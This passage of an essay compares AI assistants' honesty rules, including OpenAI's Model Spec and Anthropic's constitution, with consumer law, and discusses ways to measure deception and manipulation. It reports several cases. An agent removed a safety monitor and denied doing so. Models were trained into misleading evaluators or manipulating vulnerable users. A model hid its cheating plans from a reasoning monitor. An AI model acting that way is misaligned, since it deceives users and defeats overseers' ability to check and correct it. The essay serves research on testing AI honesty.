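A duty of loyalty to the user can make matters worse for outsiders. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to negotiate the rent on a flat, and the assistant falsely tells the landlord that the tenant has a cheaper offer elsewhere. The landlord takes €50 a month off the rent. The assistant has been loyal to the tenant and has not surprised them. The UCPD wouldn't help the landlord either, because it protects consumers against traders.

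Designers can extend the standard by asking what the person who receives a message is entitled to expect. A landlord should expect a tenant's assistant to bargain hard and keep the tenant's upper limit secret, but is entitled to expect that it won't invent offers. This works because the landlord is part of the conversation and has to make a decision based on it. It doesn't work for the victims of an attack, who never received a message, so a provider also needs rules against helping users hurt people, whatever those users expect.

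## Writing the test into rules for models and measuring compliance

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, already contains a small version of the reasonable expectations test. In one example from the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article. The model may supply them because "it's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth". The same version also tells the model to be open about anything "a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential".

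Anthropic trains its assistant, Claude, on a document it calls a constitution, published in January 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's constitution as emphasising character and virtue. Both companies ask their models for more honesty than consumer law does in some situations and less in others.

### What developers tell their models

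Both documents apply to every conversation, so a slanted account of the Great Depression violates them as much as a false claim about a laptop does. They also forbid white lies. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them, and the model may not offer a comforting prediction it has no basis for, even though consumer law doesn't cover such an answer.

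The documents are looser than the law about honest mistakes. OpenAI's rule covers "intentionally untrue statements" and the deliberate withholding of information, and Anthropic defines deception as an attempt to create a false impression. A model that misstates a battery's life by mistake has broken neither rule, although the shop using it may have broken the law. Both companies separately ask their models to express uncertainty, which narrows the gap. In one respect, OpenAI's rule on omissions is stricter than the European one. It covers deliberately withheld information that would materially change the user's understanding, even if the user isn't deciding whether to buy anything.

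The largest difference concerns instructions from businesses that build products on a model. OpenAI gives each of its rules a level of authority. Nobody can override root rules, the highest level, but the October 2025 rule against lying was only a default that a business or user could explicitly override. In OpenAI's example, a company calls its bot Fred and doesn't want customers to know that it runs on GPT-4. When a customer asks, the bot may answer that it isn't sure. OpenAI adds that a business that uses the model to mislead people may be violating its usage policies. It therefore relies on its contract with the business, though it could have told the model to refuse. A shop that ordered a human employee to mislead customers would have no defence in consumer law.

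Anthropic restricts businesses more. They may give Claude another name and personality and have it decline to say which model it is. But Claude should not directly deny being Claude, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. Fred's "I'm not sure" would probably fail under these rules, because it is a false statement about what the bot knows.

OpenAI is much stricter about its own sales. A root rule in the 2025 version barred the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal. If a user on the free plan mentions that money is tight and asks about upgrading, the model should compare the plans and may not push the paid one. The law would let almost any seller praise its own product in that situation. But the rule covers only OpenAI and other providers of language models, so a shop can still tell the model to promote the shop's goods.

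A business could also give the model a political position. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, OpenAI asked models to avoid steering users with an agenda. Yet under the October version, a business could have the model argue against affirmative action whenever the subject came up. The model did not have to tell users about the instruction, and OpenAI acknowledged that they might not know about it.

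OpenAI published its latest revision of the Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new text has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which comes close to a rule against manipulation. Objectivity is now a stronger default. Users and businesses can ask the model to take a side, but it should not assume they want this because it thinks they would like to hear it.

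Mowshowitz compared the new text with the previous version and found the order of authority basically unchanged, so businesses have probably kept much of their freedom. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. That is a serious weakness in a document full of competing values. Courts deal with the same problem by deciding difficult cases and publishing their reasons.

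Anthropic's rule on manipulation is stricter than any of the laws. Claude may change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. The rule does not require harm or "significant" impairment, so even a companion app's brief plea to stay would break it. Anthropic adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing a person in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects would upset the person if they found out.

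Like the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, this test identifies the sponsored novel as manipulative but not the companion's open plea. It also depends partly on what the model is comfortable disclosing, and a model that had learned to regard flattery as kindness might be comfortable disclosing it. Asking whether the person would be upset is better because it concerns the user, although people who enjoy flattery might not be upset by it.

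Models don't fully follow these documents. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the sycophantic GPT-4o update as a case where a model did what its developer's own document prohibited. OpenAI has since built tests of how well its models follow the Spec, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) present in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. The tests are useful, but a company that writes the rules, trains the model and designs the test can pass by making any of the three easier.

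### Legal alignment and its critics

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues propose borrowing from law, which they call "legal alignment", and describe three ways to do it. A developer can train a model to comply with the content of legal rules, teach it to interpret instructions as lawyers interpret statutes, or base its relationship with users on legal structures such as agency and fiduciary duty. A rule based on reasonable expectations mostly borrows legal content, but applying it also requires interpretation.

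John Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2022) argues that statutes and court decisions are a large record of how societies have settled conflicts between values, and that models could learn from it how to act when nobody has specified what to do. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues more narrowly that developers should design AI agents to refuse seriously illegal actions, even on a user's orders.

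Some evidence suggests that legal methods of interpretation help. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for AI*, Lucy He, Nimra Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had a panel of language models apply written principles to 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. The models often disagreed about what a principle required. They agreed more after the researchers rewrote ambiguous principles, much as a legislature amends an unclear statute, or gave the models instructions for interpreting them. However, a panel can still agree on an incorrect reading.

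One argument against relying on rules, made in Anthropic's constitution, is that a model trained to follow a narrow rule even where the rule doesn't help the user may draw a broader lesson about what kind of assistant it is. Anthropic's example is a model that always recommends professional help in emotional conversations and comes to care more about protecting itself than about the person. Training on legal tests carries the same risk, because a model trained to attach a disclosure to everything might learn that its job is to protect the provider from lawsuits.

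Another objection is that law isn't always as legitimate as the theory supposes. The FTC's draft on "truthful outputs", for example, followed an executive order, and a later government could withdraw it. A developer that trained its models to follow each new policy statement would give whichever government is in power great influence over what the models say. The general test for deception is much less exposed to political influence because it has lasted for decades, through many changes of government.

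Legal tests are also vague. Engineers who build one into a model have to settle questions that the law leaves open, such as those Gillis and colleagues encountered in the unfairness test, without a judge's authority to do so. They can at least publish their choices so that others can dispute them.

### A rule in five parts

The legal tests can be combined into one rule for replies that could affect what a user believes or does:

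1. Work out what a reasonable person who had written the user's messages would believe after reading the whole reply, including what they would infer from its omissions.
2. Check those beliefs wherever the user is entitled to rely on the reply. The request, the role the assistant has taken on and the provider's promises determine this entitlement, and neither small print nor industry habit reduces it.
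3. Correct any false belief that could change the user's decision or defeat the purpose of their question.
4. When acting as an adviser, choose as if nobody else stood to gain from the advice, and tell the user if somebody does.
5. Do not exploit a fear, need, attachment or moment of tiredness to get the user to do something, unless they asked for that kind of pressure and can stop it.

A reply is deceptive under this rule if it leaves the user with a false belief that matters, on a point where the user is entitled to rely on the reply. The duties about conflicts of interest and weaknesses apply even if every statement is true and the user fully understands it.

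The user on the free plan has little money and needs quick coding hints and help with emails. Suppose the assistant replies, "You should definitely upgrade. With money this tight, you can't risk a badly worded email," even though both plans use the same model for short tasks like these.

The user would conclude that the paid plan writes better emails, which is false. They are entitled to rely on the reply because they asked for advice about their own needs and the assistant gave it. The false belief matters because it could cost them perhaps €20 a month. The provider gains from the upgrade, and an adviser with nothing to gain would have recommended the free plan. The assistant also used the user's worry about money to sell them the upgrade. A better reply would be: "The free plan should be enough for that. We earn money if you upgrade, so I'd wait until you keep hitting the limits."

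The breaches don't always occur together. If the paid plan wrote slightly better emails, the first sentence might be defensible, but the second would still exploit the user's worry. If a shop's AI assistant recommended the shop's own headphones, the duty to choose as if nobody profited from the choice would not apply, because the assistant is acting as a salesperson. If it tells the customer, "Honestly, I'd buy these myself," that exception should end.

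The rule permits lies that don't affect a user's decisions. If Fred takes orders for a pizzeria and lies about which model he runs on, the lie hardly matters to the customer and doesn't change any decision. The same lie might matter a great deal to a lawyer who is about to send him confidential files. Consumer law also permits immaterial lies, because it covers only material deception. The developers' ban on intentional falsehoods covers these lies, so the rule should add to that ban rather than replace it.

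### Measuring false impressions

To measure the impression that a message creates, advertising lawyers add a control to the copy test. They show the tested advertisement to one randomly chosen group and the same advertisement without the disputed element to another, then ask both groups what they took from it. The calculation is:

Net deception = share misled by the tested version − share misled by the control

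Suppose an assistant writes of a laptop, "Reviewers praise its all-day battery," but the reviewers tested a model with a larger battery. Researchers show this answer to 400 people and the same answer without that sentence to another 400 (all figures here are invented). In the first group, 34% conclude that the laptop will last a working day. In the second group, 12% do, perhaps because they assume that all new laptops last that long.

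Net deception is 22 percentage points (34% − 12%). With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval is about 16 to 28 points. With only 50 people in each group, it would be about 6 to 38 points, too wide to be much use in a dispute.

The control matters because people bring mistaken beliefs with them, and an assistant shouldn't be blamed for all of them. But a net figure can also hide harm. Suppose the tested answer gave 30% of people a new false belief and corrected one that 8% already held. The share misled would rise from 12% to 34%, so the net figure would be 22 points, 8 points lower than the share the answer newly misled.

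A badly chosen control can make the result almost meaningless. If the control answer still called the laptop "perfect for long flights", it might mislead 26% of people, and net deception would fall to 8 points. A provider that chose its own controls could lower its score without changing its answers.

Omissions need a different control, one that adds the missing fact, because there is no misleading sentence to remove. Suppose an assistant recommends a book without mentioning the provider's commission, and 70% of readers believe that nobody paid for the recommendation. If a plain statement such as "The publisher pays us if you buy this" reduces that share to 25%, net deception is 45 points. If the researchers instead use a small "Sponsored" label as the control, the share might fall only to 64%. The label would have failed to inform most readers, but the provider could claim that its silence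 misled only 6% of them.

American courts use such surveys mainly in cases between competitors. They have often accepted net figures of around 15% or more as evidence that an advertisement misleads a substantial share of its audience. In 2002, for example, a federal appeals court accepted 15% in a dispute over the name of an antacid, Mylanta Night Time Strength. Applying the same threshold to assistants would be a mistake, because the tolerable figure depends on the harm an answer could cause. A figure of 5% might be tolerable for an answer about headphones, but not for one about whether chest pain needs urgent care.

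An assistant's answers also vary, so testers need to sample them and report how often they are misleading. To measure materiality, testers can tell people the truth afterwards and see how many want to change their decision, much as Salvi and colleagues did when they offered readers a chance to swap their books. To test for conflicts of interest and exploitation, they can vary the commission or the user's personal details and compare the answers.

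Surveys can't measure what users are entitled to rely on, so somebody has to decide it, and the provider shouldn't decide alone. A consumer authority or an independent panel could publish decisions on common situations, such as recommendations, health questions and companion apps, and revise them when new cases show they were wrong.

### Benchmarks for manipulation

Surveys are slow and expensive, so researchers have built automated tests. The best known is *DarkBench* (2025), by Esben Kran and colleagues. Its 660 prompts cover six categories, including favouring the developer's own products, trying to keep users attached, sycophancy, and "sneaking" (changing the meaning of a text when asked to rewrite it). The researchers gave the prompts to 14 models from five companies and had three other language models label the answers.

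The labelling models found a dark pattern in 48% of the answers on average, and rates for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy the least, at 13%.

The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke manipulative behaviour, so these figures don't mean that assistants manipulated people in half of their conversations. Each test was a single exchange and could not detect influence that builds up over months. Some of the categories are doubtful measures of manipulation, since a model that loses a nuance in a summary may just be bad at summarising. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about present assistants.

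*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, measures how well assistants support people's ability to run their own lives. It uses language models to write user queries and to grade the answers on six dimensions, such as correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. Scoring each dimension separately revealed that Anthropic's models, which did best overall, did worst at avoiding attempts to change users' values.

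Both benchmarks record what a model writes but not how it affects the reader. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured the model's writing and its effects. They had 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India talk to a model about public policy, finance or health. When instructed to manipulate people, the model used manipulative tactics and could change their beliefs and behaviour. But the number of tactics it used did not reliably predict how well it succeeded, and the results differed by country and topic.

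Any benchmark that counts tactics is seriously limited, because one quiet sentence at the right moment, such as the companion's promise of "one more thing", may influence someone more than ten clumsy appeals to guilt. Counting is still worthwhile, because a provider can do it every day and a sudden rise after an update is a good reason to look more closely.

### Language models as reasonable people

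Testers could save a lot of money if a language model could stand in for the reasonable person. In *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025), Yonathan Arbel repeated randomised experiments on legal judgements, using language models in place of people, and collected more than 10,000 simulated answers. Some of the models responded to changes in a case much as people had. When judging negligence, for instance, they gave more weight to social norms than to whether a precaution was worth its cost, as ordinary people do, contrary to what textbooks generally teach.

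El and Zou's sales experiment is also encouraging. Simulated customers and human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitches at almost the same rate. But the two groups may have liked different pitches, and predicting which pitch people prefer is easier than predicting what a pitch leads them to believe.

Simulated people have known biases. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that models' answers to opinion polls matched some groups of Americans much better than others, and that asking a model to answer as a member of a given group didn't fully correct this. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT's simulated survey respondents gave roughly the right averages but varied too little, and that the same prompt gave different results a few months later. Low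 variation is a particular problem for a test of deception, because the law often protects a minority of readers who misunderstand.

A language model also reads every word, so a simulated reader, unlike many people in the book experiment, would probably notice a "Sponsored" label, draw the right conclusion and report that the answer was clear. It isn't affected by fatigue or the loss of a job, as a real user might be. Testers can tell it to imagine these conditions, but they would then be measuring how the model expects people in those conditions to respond.

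A sensible approach is to have models screen thousands of answers and people judge a random sample, including answers that the models passed. If simulated readers put net deception at 5 points and real readers put it at 22, the tester knows that the simulation underestimates deception by 17 points for that kind of answer.

### Training to pass

Once a provider can measure deception, it can train a model to score well on that measure. It is uncertain whether this makes the model honest, and several experiments give reasons for concern.

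Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with the standard technique of rewarding answers that human evaluators prefer. The evaluators had limited time to check answers to difficult reading and programming questions. Training made the models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right, but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by about 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming ones.

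El and Zou also trained the models to win over simulated voters and social media users, with more mixed results than in sales. The share of campaign statements containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama and from 5.7% to about 7% for Qwen. The share of social media posts containing disinformation more than doubled for Qwen, from 1.7% to between 4.0% and 4.8%, but fell for Llama, from 7.8% to between 5.5% and 6.6%. Rewarding approval therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful, and a developer can't predict whether it will.

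A provider using the five-part rule would reward answers that leave people with true beliefs, which is a much better target than the approval these researchers rewarded. But the model would still learn from whatever the test can detect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams and colleagues (2024) simulated users and found that a model could learn to manipulate susceptible users and treat everyone else properly, even when the susceptible made up just 2% of users. If a model misled only that 2%, net deception across all users could never exceed two percentage points, far below anything a court has treated as substantial. Testers therefore need to report results separately for users who seem lonely, anxious or short of money.

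Training a model against a detector can also teach it to avoid detection. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. After enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans.

For many purposes it doesn't matter whether a model is honest or has only learned which answers pass the test. Consumer law has never required shopkeepers to be sincere, and it is satisfied if a customer comes away with true beliefs about a laptop. This works as long as the test resembles the situations the model will meet. But no test can cover every situation, and a model that has only learned the passing answers may behave quite differently in a new one. For example, a survey of readers could not have exposed the agent that removed a safety monitor and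 denied it, because readers had no way of knowing the denial was false, but a log of the agent's actions could have.

Testers can check whether a model's honesty extends beyond what it was trained to do. They could train a model to be candid about products, then check whether it also admits mistakes in its own code, which the training never rewarded. For the *MASK* benchmark, Richard Ren and colleagues (2025) asked models what they believed in neutral circumstances, then pressured them to say something else. The larger models knew more but were no more likely to stick to their stated beliefs. OpenAI says it is exploring new training methods to help its models learn the values behind the Spec, as Newsroom America reports, and has promised to share results. The most informative results would come from outside testers using situations that OpenAI had kept out of training.
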